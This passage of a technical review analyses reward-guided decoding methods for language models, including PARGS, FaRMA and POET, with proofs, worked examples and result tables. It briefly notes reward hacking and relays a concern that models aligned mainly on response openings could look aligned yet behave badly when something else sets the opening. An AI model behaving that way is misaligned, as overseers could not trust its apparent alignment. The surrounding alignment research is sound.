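The slope of the loss with respect to the score gap $d$ is $\sigma(d) - c$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(d) = c$. At that gap, the Bradley–Terry model predicts the true win rate $c$. This is the paper's central lemma, which assumes unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible reward model. It also covers openings of different lengths.

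Suppose the judge in the example tree always prefers the text with higher utility, and each ending is as common in the data as it is under the reference model. A text that starts with A beats one that starts with B only if it is A1, which happens with probability 0.2. The gap is therefore $\log(0.2/0.8) = -1.39$, so B gets the higher score. Comparing A1 with B1 produces a training pair in which A wins, but pairs in which B wins are four times as common overall.

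So PARGS does not need every pair to keep its ranking when the texts are truncated. Instead, it learns a more reasonable rule, that an opening is good if texts starting with it usually win their comparisons. Later experiments on truncated preferences directly address the separate question of whether full and truncated rankings agree in real data.

The win rate depends on who wrote the endings. If the data came from better writers who completed A as A1 80% of the time, the gap would be +1.39 and A would score higher. Preference data often come from people or other models, which may complete a text differently from the model that PARGS steers. Steering the rest of the text also makes good endings more likely, and the scores don't reflect this.

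A win rate also carries little information about the size of a win. Raising the utility of A1 from 1 to 100 would lift the average utility after A to 20, compared with 0.55 after B. With the same judge, A would still win only 20% of the time, and its score would stay 1.39 below B's.

Real judges are less consistent, which helps a little. If the judge instead follows the Bradley–Terry model with the original utilities as scores, the text starting with A wins about 41% of the time. The gap is then −0.34, almost the same as the difference in average utility, −0.35, because the logistic function is nearly straight for small differences. When utilities are close together, PARGS therefore learns a target very similar to that of controlled decoding, though averaged over the endings in the preference data.

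The assumption of unlimited data is also unrealistic. With one pair of responses per prompt, a given pair of openings usually has only one label, so its observed win rate is 0 or 1. The network has to estimate the true win rate from similar prompts. This is probably feasible for common features of good writing, but much harder for a token whose merit depends on the details of one question.

### A circle of preferences

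The lemma can fail even with unlimited data, because it requires scores that reproduce the win rate for every pair of openings at once, and sometimes no such scores exist.

Suppose three openings each have three equally likely completions, with these utilities:

| Opening | Utilities of its completions | Beats | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C | 2, 4, 9 | D | 5/9 |
| D | 1, 6, 8 | E | 5/9 |
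| E | 3, 5, 7 | C | 5/9 |

Take C against D. The completion worth 2 beats one of D's three completions, the one worth 4 also beats one, and the one worth 9 beats all three, which makes five wins out of nine. The other rows work out the same way. (Dice with these numbers on their faces are a well-known puzzle, since whichever die one player picks, the other can pick a better one.)

The lemma would require

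$$r(C) - r(D) = r(D) - r(E) = r(E) - r(C) = \log \tfrac{5}{4} \approx 0.22.$$

But the three differences must add up to zero, and here they would add up to 0.67. The proof assumes that a flexible enough reward model can match any win rates, but even a model that can give each opening any score must predict win rates from the differences between those scores. The judge in this example is consistent about finished texts, so the circular preference comes entirely from cutting them short.

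If all three comparisons are equally common in the data, the best compromise is to give the openings equal scores. The model then predicts 50% instead of 56%, which does little harm, especially as all three openings have an average utility of 5. The error can be larger if the data never compare E with C. The other two comparisons then give C a score 0.45 higher than E's, so the model predicts that C beats E 61% of the time, when it actually does so 44% of the time.

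PARGS relies heavily on such indirect comparisons. During generation, it compares tokens that follow the same prefix, but two responses in a preference dataset have usually diverged long before most of the points where they are cut. Strong circles are probably uncommon in real text, but even without one, the scores of two tokens that follow the same prefix often depend on comparisons with other openings rather than with each other.

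### A different policy at every length

Rashid and colleagues also work out how PARGS relates to fine-tuning on preferences. The exact solution of the fine-tuning objective, given in the first section for whole texts, has a counterpart for openings of a fixed length $i$:

$$\pi_i(p \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_i(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(p \mid x)\, \exp\big(\beta\, r(x, p)\big).$$

If the prefix $s'$ has $i$ tokens and $s$ has $i-1$, the PARGS probability of the token between them satisfies

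$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \frac{\pi_i(s' \mid x)}{\pi_{i-1}(s \mid x)}.$$

Dividing the two expressions shows why. The result is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s) \exp(\beta\, r(s'))$ times factors that do not depend on $a$. For a single fine-tuned model, the probability of a token is also a ratio, but with the same policy in the numerator and denominator. Here the two policies can assign different probabilities to the prefix $s$, so the distribution of the whole text generally does not match either policy.

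The ratio's denominator is the same for every candidate token, so it doesn't affect the choice. PARGS picks each token exactly as the policy for that length would, given the prefix, and then switches to the policy for the next length. These choices would all be consistent with a single policy if the scores satisfied the soft Bellman equation weighted by the reference model, but nothing in the training makes win rates satisfy it.

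In the example tree, this matters little at $\beta = 1$ but a lot at $\beta = 10$. With the Bradley–Terry judge from above and a reference model that starts with A or B equally often, PARGS starts with A 41% of the time at $\beta = 1$, and the exact fine-tuned policy does so 44% of the time. At $\beta = 10$, the figures are 3% and 94%. The exact policy, like DPO's token rewards, accounts for the good ending after A, whereas PARGS relies on a win rate in which the bad ending is four times as common. PARGS's average utility is 0.59, compared with 0.97 for the exact policy.

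Rashid and colleagues present this as a necessary trade-off, because computing exact token probabilities requires summing over every possible continuation. PARGS avoids the sum, but its policy can be far from the exact one when steering is strong.

### Results on three writing tasks

The main experiments used GPT-2 Large for summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR), Llama 2 7B for single-turn dialogue (HH) and Zephyr 7B for general instructions (UltraFeedback). A separate reward model, trained on finished text, graded 100 outputs per method. The table gives average rewards with standard errors.

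| Method | Summaries | Dialogue | UltraFeedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top-k sampling | −0.11 ± 0.28 | −1.42 ± 0.21 | −0.18 ± 0.12 |
| Controlled decoding | 0.32 ± 0.33 | −1.08 ± 0.21 | −0.04 ± 0.01 |
| ARGS | 1.57 ± 0.21 | −0.97 ± 0.19 | 0.01 ± 0.12 |
| PARGS, greedy | 2.06 ± 0.20 | −0.97 ± 0.18 | 0.21 ± 0.12 |
| PARGS, sampled | 2.36 ± 0.20 | −0.88 ± 0.19 | 0.21 ± 0.09 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.2 ± 0.19 | 0.17 ± 0.18 | 1.15 ± 0.08 |
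| DPO | 0.81 ± 0.26 | −0.79 ± 0.31 | −0.57 ± 0.09 |
| PPO | 2.41 ± 0.23 | not tested | not tested |

PARGS did best on summaries, where it clearly beat ARGS and roughly matched PPO without fine-tuning the language model. On dialogue, its lead over ARGS was well within the margin of error. On UltraFeedback, its lead was small, although a prompt-by-prompt test gave a p-value of 0.04. Best-of-10 was far ahead on both dialogue and UltraFeedback. If the grader was also the model that chose among the ten responses, this baseline had an unfair advantage, but GPT-4 preferred it too.

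Only part of the gain on summaries comes from the new labels. ARGS is greedy, so the fairer comparison is with greedy PARGS, which accounts for 0.49 of the 0.79 points, and sampling adds the rest. The PARGS reward model also started from a finished-text model and was trained for an extra epoch on openings. An extra epoch on finished summaries would have been a useful control. PARGS scored only 1.64, barely above ARGS, with as many truncated pairs as original pairs. It scored 2.32 with 1.5 times as many, and did not improve further with up to three times as many.

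The method is also sensitive to its settings. In a separate test on summaries with $\beta = 1.5$, increasing the number of candidates from 10 to 15 cut the average reward from 3.88 to 2.07. (The same settings scored 2.36 in the main experiment, so the two tests presumably used different graders or posts.) With a perfect prefix score, a few more candidates should not lower the reward this much. The extra candidates are less likely tokens, which produce less familiar prefixes, and the reward model may overrate some of these. Changing the settings can affect the reward more than switching between PARGS and ARGS, so the comparison is fair only if both methods were tuned equally carefully.

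Controlled decoding did surprisingly badly on summaries in Rashid and colleagues' experiments, but they tested it token by token, which was its weaker form in Mudgal and colleagues' experiments. Rashid and colleagues also argue that its scorer needs retraining for each new language model. However, Mudgal and colleagues' scorer, used blockwise, performed about as well as best-of-K on a different PaLM 2 model without retraining.

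### What GPT-4 and human judges preferred

GPT-4 compared PARGS with the other methods on the same tasks. Each cell gives the percentage of wins, ties and losses for PARGS.

| PARGS against | Summaries | Dialogue | UltraFeedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controlled decoding | 75 / 0 / 25 | 52 / 8 / 40 | 53 / 13 / 34 |
| ARGS | 73 / 0 / 27 | 49 / 11 / 40 | 42 / 23 / 35 |
| Best-of-10 | 55 / 0 / 45 | 36 / 11 / 53 | 29 / 19 / 52 |
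| DPO | 59 / 1 / 40 | 27 / 14 / 59 | 65 / 7 / 28 |
| PPO | 56 / 0 / 44 | not tested | not tested |

These results agree with the average rewards. The advantage over ARGS is large on summaries. If GPT-4 also judged about 100 outputs per comparison, the leads of 9 and 7 points on the other tasks could easily be due to chance. The win over DPO on UltraFeedback means little, because DPO scored below plain top-k sampling there, so its training evidently went badly.

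Six people also rated UltraFeedback responses without knowing which method had produced them. In 20 comparisons with ARGS, PARGS won 9, tied 10 and lost 1. It beat controlled decoding by 10 to 6 and DPO by 12 to 3, with the remaining comparisons tied. The result against ARGS would be unusual by chance, but half of those comparisons were ties.

For English-to-German translation, Rashid and colleagues used a dataset of machine translations that people had corrected, and treated the corrected version as the preferred one. This suits the labelling rule unusually well, because a correction often leaves most of the sentence unchanged, and the two versions first differ near the mistake. Greedy decoding with Gemma 2B scored 31.7 BLEU, ARGS 29.4 and greedy PARGS 33.2. The errors on these averages are around 3.5 points, so the results at most suggest this ordering of the three methods.

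### The cost of scoring every candidate

PARGS generates one response but calls the reward model ten times for every token. Rashid and colleagues estimate that these calls add 0.47 times the language model's own computation for Llama 2 7B, and 4.3 times for the much smaller GPT-2 Large. Best-of-10 always adds 9 times the language model's computation for one response, because it generates nine extra responses.

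The estimate is too low for DeBERTa, the reward model they used in these two cases. It counts only the processing of one new token per candidate, which assumes that the reward model can reuse its earlier calculations. Deng and Raffel explain that this works only for a model that reads in one direction, because adding a token doesn't change its representation of the earlier text. With GPT-2 Small as the reward model, they put the extra computation for steering a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model at 3%. DeBERTa reads in both directions, so it has to process the whole prefix again for each candidate. By the same arithmetic, a prefix of 100 tokens would raise the overhead for Llama 2 from 0.47 to about 47 times, well above the computation needed for best-of-10. The delay would grow less than this, since a graphics processor can handle many tokens in parallel.

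The UltraFeedback experiment avoided the problem by using Phi-1.5, which reads from left to right. Phi-1.5 has 1.3 billion parameters, so calling it ten times per token still took nearly twice as much computation as running Zephyr itself. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) later reduced the ten calls to one.

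## Tests of whether rankings survive truncation

PARGS treats the opening of a preferred response as better than the opening of a rejected one. Its lemma shows how this can work even when many of the labels are wrong, but does not establish how often they are wrong in real data. There are also three separate claims to test: that openings carry enough signal to train a reward model, that they predict which full response will be preferred, and that the preferred response's opening is itself better. For example, if good answers in a dataset tend to begin with a heading, the heading predicts which answer will be preferred without making that answer better.

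### Training on part of each response

Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, cut both responses in each pair to the same fraction of their length, kept the original label, and trained reward models on the shortened pairs. They started from a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma and tested on RewardBench, where a model picks the better of two responses. The first three datasets in the table contain responses by language models, while those in SHP were written by people. The figures are accuracy in percent.

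| Training data | Full text | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork | 75.85 | 75.88 | 76.35 | 70.00 | 69.92 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.91 | 73.27 | 71.94 | 70.18 | 63.55 |
| RLHFlow | 65.96 | 72.16 | 69.71 | 62.44 | 55.62 |
| SHP | 70.08 | 70.56 | 69.89 | 68.82 | 67.12 |

Half of each response was about as useful as all of it. With only 25%, the UltraFeedback model lost over 40% of its advantage over guessing, which would score 50%, and the RLHFlow model lost about two thirds. Qi and colleagues also describe the losses at 33% and 25% as small, which understates them.

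The apparent gains from truncation are less convincing. On RLHFlow, the improvement at 50% came entirely from RewardBench's reasoning category, where accuracy rose from 59.84% to 83.74%. On Skywork, reasoning accuracy rose from 70.43% to 81.01% at 40%, but chat accuracy fell from 80.73% to 70.39%. At 33%, reasoning accuracy fell back to 70.64%. Perhaps training on full responses gave the models a bias, such as favouring length. But such erratic changes could also be chance variation between training runs, and the paper reports no repeated runs.

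These results support the claim that openings contain enough information to train a reward model, at least when they include about 40% of the text or more. They don't show that the labels on the openings are correct, since a reward model can learn from labels that are often wrong, as with PARGS.

Qi and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on the Skywork data. The model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 21.45% to 24.90% with full responses, 25.19% with the first half and 24.85% with the first 40%. With the first quarter it was 21.13%, so the benefit disappeared. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, which gives each score a standard error of roughly 1.5 points. Training on full responses gained only 3.45 points, so the test is too coarse to establish that half a response is as good as a whole one.

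### Predicting the winner and writing the opening

To test prediction more directly, Qi and colleagues used an existing DPO model to add up the token rewards over the opening of each Skywork response, then checked whether the preferred response had the higher total. Agreement with the human label was already high for short openings and rose with longer ones, and the same pattern held for SHP. This is reasonable evidence that openings often predict the winner, but weaker evidence that the preferred response's opening is itself better, because DPO's token rewards include the value of what is likely to follow.

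The decoding experiments used the same DPO model and its reference model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them was high for the first tokens and then fell considerably. In one experiment, the DPO model generated only the first few tokens and the reference model finished the response. In another, the DPO model generated a token only where the divergence exceeded a threshold. Both methods achieved higher reward for a given total divergence than blending the two models' probabilities at every token.

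A reference model can often finish well if a better model starts the response. But later tokens can still matter to a reader even when the two models diverge little on them. If a reply begins with a refusal, for example, both models will probably continue refusing and agree on most of the remaining tokens. The experiment also compares typical openings from two models, so it gives little evidence of how often the preferred response in a pair has the better opening.

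### Quality or surface features

Truncation can remove misleading material from the end of a response, which Qi and colleagues suggest reduces some reward hacking. However, many surface features appear at the start, so a reward model trained on openings can still learn to favour a stock phrase or a certain layout.

Cutting by percentage also preserves relative length. If responses of 400 and 200 tokens are cut in half, the first is still twice as long as the second. None of the experiments separates these cues from quality. An experiment could do so by rewriting both openings in the same format and at the same length, then measuring how much of the accuracy remains.

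The SHP experiment tests whether the early signal arises because language models write from left to right. Accuracy on SHP fell by only 3 points when training used a quarter of each response, so the signal is not limited to machine-written text. But people also mostly write from beginning to end, and judges may decide before they finish reading.

Qi and colleagues warn about their own results, writing that alignment with truncated data "only improves the performance on metrics" and may move models further from human values. They are concerned that current training mostly changes how a response begins, with the rest following from that beginning. A model trained this way could look well aligned on ordinary prompts but behave badly when something else determines how its response begins.

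### Comparing openings directly

In *From Outcomes to Processes*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) call rank preservation under truncation "score consistency". A reward model has this property if, whenever it scores one finished text at least as high as another, it also scores any opening of the first at least as high as the opening of the same length from the second. They prove that a reward model with this property can guide a language model to the highest-scoring text one token at a time.

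In the example tree, the condition forces openings A and B to tie. A1 beats B1, so A must score at least as high as B, but B1 beats A2, so B must score at least as high as A. The score therefore cannot be used to choose between them, and the proof does not account for this case. A consistent score can favour A over B only if every text that starts with A beats every text that starts with B, which will rarely be true of openings a few words long.

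Xie and colleagues then measured how often judgments of two replies' openings matched the label for the full replies in HH-RLHF, a dataset of paired dialogue replies. Ordinary reward models scored the preferred reply's opening higher for 57% of pairs at 5 tokens and 60% at 50 tokens. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, standing in for human judges, agreed with the label on fewer than 45% of pairs at 5 tokens and fewer than 65% at 50. Ties may partly explain why their agreement at 5 tokens was below 50%, because two replies can easily begin with the same five tokens.

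These figures are much less encouraging than those of Qi and colleagues, although the two sets are hard to compare. Fifty tokens may be a large or small share of a reply, and Mudgal and colleagues found that preferences in this kind of dialogue are hard to predict even from complete text.

Xie and colleagues also tested reward models trained on truncated pairs. In one version, every opening received the label of its finished response, much as in PARGS. The other version dropped pairs where a reward model trained on full responses disagreed with the label, and gave more weight to pairs where that model was confident. They used each version to guide two language models with six search methods, and had GPT-4 compare the output with unguided text.

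The version with unfiltered labels had a lower win-or-tie rate than the ordinary reward model in 11 of 12 comparisons, while the filtered version had a higher rate in 11 of 12. With ARGS and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the rates were 56.33% for the ordinary reward model, 46.00% with unfiltered labels and 57.00% with filtered labels. In a published example about scrambled eggs, the model guided by unfiltered labels wrote "Stir stir stir. Serve serve serve." Most of the individual differences are small, but the pattern suggests that wrong labels on openings make the generated text worse. The pattern is also consistent with PARGS's small gains over ARGS on dialogue.

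Even after filtered training, reward models agreed with the full-text label on only about 65% of pairs when responses were truncated to 50 tokens. For this kind of dialogue, the first 50 tokens predict the preferred response better than chance but far from reliably.

### Cutting both responses to the same length

In *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) address a mismatch in DPO, whose loss gives early tokens no more weight than later ones even though a bad early token can spoil the rest of the response. Their method, POET, cuts the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one, then trains as usual. The shorter response stays complete, so this usually removes less text than cutting a fixed percentage would.

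They prove that comparing openings leads to the same optimal policy as comparing whole texts, provided the comparison counts both the reward so far and the optimal value of what comes next. Preference data do not meet this condition, because the labels depend on the endings the writers happened to produce. The proof also works for openings of different lengths, so it doesn't explain why equal lengths should help.

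Their measurements come closer to testing whether an opening should inherit the label of its full response. They took 1,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, cut the responses at various points, and had language models write several new endings for each opening. A reward model scored the results. On average, the preferred response's opening led to higher-scoring text. The gap appeared early, grew with the length of the opening and then levelled off. Since the endings were new, this is evidence about the openings themselves, though there could still be many pairs in which the rejected response had the better opening.

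A second check tested individual pairs. After the longer response was cut, a model completed it again, and the reward model compared the new version with the unchanged shorter response. The original ranking survived in 91.4% to 98.5% of cases, depending on the data. These results support POET's mild cuts, which remove only 20 tokens if the two responses are 300 and 280 tokens long, but they provide little evidence about openings of 5 or 50 tokens.

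POET improved results on AlpacaEval, often by a lot. With DPO, the length-corrected win rate rose from 12.9% to 24.7% for a Mistral model and from 16.9% to 28.4% for a Llama 3 base model. Gains were smaller for models already trained to follow instructions, and their raw win rates with DPO fell as responses became shorter, from 63.3% to 58.2% for Llama 3 Instruct and from 76.1% to 72.2% for Gemma 2.

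An ablation with Mistral separates the effect of equal length from the effect of truncation in general. SimPO is a variant of DPO that scores a response by its average log-probability per token and needs no reference model. The table gives length-corrected win rates by the amount of text that remained after truncation.

| Training | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO, share of each response's own length | 14.1 | 17.2 | 16.2 | 12.9 |
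| DPO, share of the shorter length | 23.5 | 24.9 | 26.7 | 24.7 |
| SimPO, share of each response's own length | 12.5 | 17.0 | 11.9 | 20.0 |
| SimPO, share of the shorter length | 19.9 | 26.1 | 24.5 | 24.2 |

For DPO, equalising the lengths added far more than cutting by percentage, the method Qi and colleagues used. A plausible reason is that DPO sums token rewards, so a difference in length can help it separate two responses regardless of their content.

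Most of POET's gain with DPO probably comes from removing length differences rather than from concentrating on early tokens. SamPO, which computes DPO's reward from a random subset of tokens to remove the effect of length, scored 22.4% without favouring openings. D²PO, which gives each successive token less weight, scored only 15.1%. This explanation works less well for SimPO, which already averages over length. SamPO did not help SimPO, but POET raised its score from 20.0% to 24.2%.

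Xiao and colleagues say that POET depends on rankings surviving truncation. In one of three settings with Llama 3 and SimPO, the ranking survived in 93.8% of pairs and POET lowered the win rate by 2.8 points. In the other two, it survived in at least 98.5% of pairs and POET helped. However, the Mistral experiments still showed large gains on data with a measured rate of only 91.4%. Xiao and colleagues attribute that low rate to the model that wrote the new endings, which behaves differently from the models used to create the dataset. The Mistral result could equally mean that ranking survival only partly explains when POET helps.

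The clearest evidence that the start of a response can indicate its ranking comes from safety. After DPO training on pairs in which the safer response was preferred, the Mistral model responded safely to 45.2% of harmful requests, and POET raised this to 82.1%. A safe response often begins with a refusal, so its first few words may settle the comparison, which is less likely in most other kinds of writing.

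### When the deciding error comes late

A text can begin correctly and still end wrong. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* gives the example of answering "Rome, GA" when asked for the capital of Italy. The first word is right, but the state abbreviation makes the answer wrong.

The same problem is more serious in reasoning. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) counts a partial solution as wrong only from its first error onward. If a losing ten-step solution first goes wrong at step 9, its first eight steps are correct, but truncation labels all eight correct openings as worse than the winner's. If the first error is at step 3, only two correct openings get that label.

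The location of errors therefore affects how many labels are wrong. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) examined mathematical reasoning by 14 models and found that first errors were most common at steps 3 to 5, which favors truncation. However, *FoE* (2026) found that new errors continue to arise in long reasoning, so a correct start does not guarantee that the rest is correct. It also found that models that continue past their first solution tend to produce worse ones.

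An early error doesn't always decide the outcome either. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (*Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, 2025) inserted numerical errors into correct solutions to school maths problems and had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model continue from there. In four-step solutions, an error at step 2 reduced accuracy by 14.64 points, one at step 3 by 29.56 and one at step 4 by 51.69. The model often recovered from an early mistake but had little opportunity to correct one in the last step. A solution with an error in its opening can therefore still beat one that starts correctly.

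How often a model recovers from an error also depends on the task. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered one step in a model's correct reasoning and had the model continue. For one Gemma model, the error carried through to the final answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on multiple-choice knowledge questions and 40.9% on hard reasoning tasks. Task difficulty mattered much more than the kind of error. With numerical errors alone, the share still rose from 3.9% on school mathematics to 64.5% on multistep arithmetic from the hard tasks. Flaws in an opening may therefore predict failure much better on hard problems than on easy ones.

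*Adaptive Blockwise Search* generates several candidates for each block of text and keeps the best. On school mathematics, drawing more candidates for early blocks worked better than spreading them evenly or drawing more for later ones. The reward model had been trained to detect errors in intermediate steps, so this result does not support using labels copied from finished solutions. The paper suggests that later text may matter more in stories with a plot twist or code with a final return statement.

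*Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) found that a reward model's scores after 32 to 64 tokens predicted its final scores well enough to drop weak solutions early. Scores that predict the same model's final scores may still fail to predict whether an answer is correct, but accuracy did improve by up to 3.5% with one language model.

The same question applies to long summaries, outside mathematics. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (Yang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) divided summaries into fifths and measured how well the source document supported each part. For Llama 3.1 8B with documents of about 8,000 tokens, the score fell from 0.76 in the first fifth to 0.61 in the last. Most of the models tested showed a similar decline, but Mistral 7B often scored lowest near the beginning. Scores for human-written news summaries dipped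 in the middle and recovered.

Late errors change a ranking only if one summary has more of them. If two summaries deteriorate equally, the one with the better opening may still be better overall. But if they start equally well and only one deteriorates, applying the full summaries' ranking to their openings trains the reward model to prefer one of two equally good openings.

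## Scoring unfinished text by its best completion

A label copied from a finished response depends on how that response happened to end. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, by Rashid and colleagues, who also developed PARGS, instead proposes scoring an unfinished text by its best possible completion. It also introduces a reward model that takes much less compute to run.

### One call for every next token

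Calling the reward model separately for every candidate token adds up quickly. PARGS made an average of 584 calls to write a 58-token summary.

The new method, FaRMA (Faster Reward Model for Alignment), calls its reward model once per generated token. The reward model has the architecture of a language model, so it takes in the prefix $s$ and outputs one number for every token in the vocabulary. Each number is the score of $s$ followed by that token. The score of a finished text is the number for the end token, given everything before it. FaRMA uses these scores in the same sampling rule as PARGS, but it can consider more candidates without further calls.

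According to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a 2024 method called ARM already scored all candidates in one query, using a simplified approximation of a reward model. *GenARM* (2024) also trains a reward model to predict next-token rewards directly.

Scoring all the candidates in a single call seems to be slightly less accurate than scoring each one separately. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *$Q\sharp$*, tested both designs for steering Llama models on mathematics. Separate calls gave 82.3% accuracy on school problems and 67.4% on competition problems, compared with 81.4% and 66.4% for the single call. The researchers suggest that separate calls do better because they use more computation on each token.

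### The highest score still within reach

FaRMA defines the score of a prefix as the reward of the best finished text that begins with it:

$$V(s) = \max \{\, r(y) : y \text{ begins with } s \,\}.$$

PPR used the highest utility among a handful of sampled outputs, whereas this maximum covers every possible text. Nobody can search them all, so Rashid and colleagues replace the search with a condition on neighbouring prefixes:

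$$V(s) = \max_a V(s'),$$

where $s'$ is $s$ with token $a$ added. This is the hard Bellman equation for a reward that comes only at the end. If finished texts have the right scores, the condition gives the right score to every prefix one token short of the end, then to every prefix two tokens short, and so on back to the prompt. Rashid (2026), in *Efficient Inference-time Control and Alignment*, a doctoral thesis, writes out this proof by induction.

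The condition determines the prefix scores that ARGS leaves arbitrary. In the example tree, A must score 1.0, like A1, and B must score 0.6, like B1.

Training alternates between two losses. One is the usual Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of finished texts. The other penalises violations of the condition:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[V(s) - \max_a V(s')\Big]^2.$$

The second loss needs no preference labels, but it can't be used alone, because a model that gave every text the same score would satisfy it perfectly. The one-call design makes this loss practical, because a conventional reward model would need a separate call for every token in the vocabulary to find the maximum. Rashid and colleagues switched between the losses three to seven times, using 6,000 to 8,000 examples for each loss at a time.

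They prove that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, no prefix can score higher than a prefix of the best text. PARGS and controlled decoding lack this guarantee. In their counterexample for controlled decoding, one prefix leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and another always leads to 4. Controlled decoding scores the prefixes by their average rewards, 0 and 4, so it prefers the second even though only the first can lead to the best text.

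The maximum is hard to learn. It covers the whole vocabulary, but preference data contain only one or two continuations of most prefixes, so most of the scores it compares are extrapolations. Taking the maximum also favors tokens whose scores are too high. If 100,000 tokens were all equally good and their scores had independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score would be about 0.44 too high. This error would carry over into the target for the previous prefix, where it could grow.

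The second loss also uses only prefixes of preferred responses. Training does not directly enforce the condition on the other prefixes a steered model will write, including some that resemble the openings of rejected responses.

### Quality and speed

The experiments used a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model for summaries of Reddit posts, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model for dialogue (HH) and Zephyr 7B for general instructions (UltraFeedback). A separate reward model, trained on finished text, scored 100 summaries, and 50 responses for each of the other two tasks. The table gives average rewards, with total generation time in minutes in brackets. CARDS generates text one segment at a time and uses a reward threshold to choose which segments to keep.

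| Method | Summaries | Dialogue | UltraFeedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 0.98 (2) | 1.18 (2) | −1.62 (5) |
| Controlled decoding | 1.15 (29) | 1.24 (27) | not tested |
| ARGS | 1.46 (32) | 1.41 (26) | −1.35 (48) |
| PARGS | 1.56 (31) | 1.63 (31) | −1.01 (50) |
| FaRMA | 2.05 (5) | 1.80 (5) | −1.20 (11) |
| CARDS | 1.73 (17) | 1.92 (20) | not tested |
| DPO | 2.08 (2) | 1.73 (2) | −1.22 (5) |
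| PPO | 2.05 (2) | 1.92 (2) | not tested |

FaRMA was about five to six times as fast as the methods that score candidates separately, but took two to two and a half times as long as the reference model alone. With a 400-million-parameter reward model, dialogue generation took 2 minutes, the same as without steering to the nearest minute, and the average reward was 1.49. Training FaRMA for the summary task on one graphics processor took 82 minutes and 8 GB of memory, compared with 254 minutes and 28 GB for DPO.

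The gain in quality is less certain. The standard errors are between 0.12 and 0.31, so FaRMA's lead over PARGS is about two standard errors on summaries and well within the noise on dialogue. PARGS was ahead on UltraFeedback, also within the noise. Length may have helped FaRMA on dialogue, where its replies averaged 90 tokens and PARGS's averaged 77. Greater length can't explain FaRMA's lead on summaries, because its summaries were the shortest among the four token-level methods.

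CARDS can also get a higher reward by running longer. Rashid and colleagues set its threshold to DPO's average reward, but with a higher threshold it reached a reward of 2.60 on summaries in 78 minutes and 2.81 on dialogue in 50 minutes.

Summaries with high reward were not always accurate. In one published example, a woman complains that her boyfriend of six months never suggests plans. FaRMA's summary says that she always initiates plans "while he's more likely to reach out and suggest plans". DPO's summary contains a similar mistake, and PPO's is correct.

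The most encouraging later result is for grammar correction. In *Beyond Reference-Based Evaluation*, which shares authors with the original paper, Wu, Johnson and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on human judgments of corrected sentences. FaRMA's average reward was 3.53, compared with 3.02 for the unsteered model, 2.98 for ARGS and 2.96 for PARGS. With GPT-5 as the judge, FaRMA's corrections won 63% to 68% of comparisons with those of the other three.

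None of these experiments separates the effect of the best-completion rule from that of the new architecture, because FaRMA introduced both at once. Separating them would require training a one-call reward model to predict the average final reward, with everything else unchanged.

### A start that usually ends badly

On the example tree, FaRMA prefers A to B, by 1.0 to 0.6. The reference model usually follows A with the bad ending, and how much steering changes this depends on $\beta$. At $\beta = 1$, FaRMA follows A with the good ending about 40% of the time, for an average utility of 0.40, compared with 0.55 after B. A is the worse start here because its score is based on an ending that the steered model usually fails to write. At $\beta = 5$, FaRMA writes the good ending 97% of the time, and A is the better start.

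Rashid and colleagues argue that a prefix score should not depend on the reference model, because that model is what needs improving. This makes sense if steering is strong enough to overcome the reference model's tendencies, but with weaker steering, those tendencies still largely determine how the text will end.

### The exact score for a fine-tuned policy

There is a score that accounts for the strength of steering exactly. The best policy under a drift penalty gives each finished text a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \exp(\beta\, r(y))$. To find the probability of the next token, add up the probabilities of all texts that begin with $s'$ and divide by the total for all texts that begin with $s$. In each sum, the reference model's probability of the prefix factors out, leaving an average over its completions:

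$$\pi(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[\exp(\beta\, r(y)) \mid s'\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[\exp(\beta\, r(y)) \mid s\big]}.$$

The denominator is the same for every candidate token. If the prefix score is

$$V_\beta(s) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[\exp(\beta\, r(y)) \mid s\big],$$

then choosing tokens with probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s) \exp(\beta V_\beta(s'))$ reproduces the fine-tuned policy exactly. Zhou and colleagues reach the same formula by unrolling the soft Bellman equation, and note that it was already known. It relies on each token leading to exactly one next prefix.

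At $\beta = 1$, the score for A is $\log(0.2 e^{1} + 0.8 e^{0}) = 0.295$, and the score for B is $\log(0.5 e^{0.6} + 0.5 e^{0.5}) = 0.551$. The table gives the scores for other values of $\beta$. The last two columns show how often the exact policy and FaRMA's rule would start with A if the reference model were equally likely to start with either token.

| $\beta$ | Exact score of A | Exact score of B | Exact policy starts with A | FaRMA's rule starts with A |
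| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near 0 | 0.200 | 0.550 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.295 | 0.551 | 44% | 60% |
| 5 | 0.683 | 0.556 | 65% | 88% |
| 10 | 0.839 | 0.562 | 94% | 98% |
| Very large | 1.000 | 0.600 | 100% | 100% |

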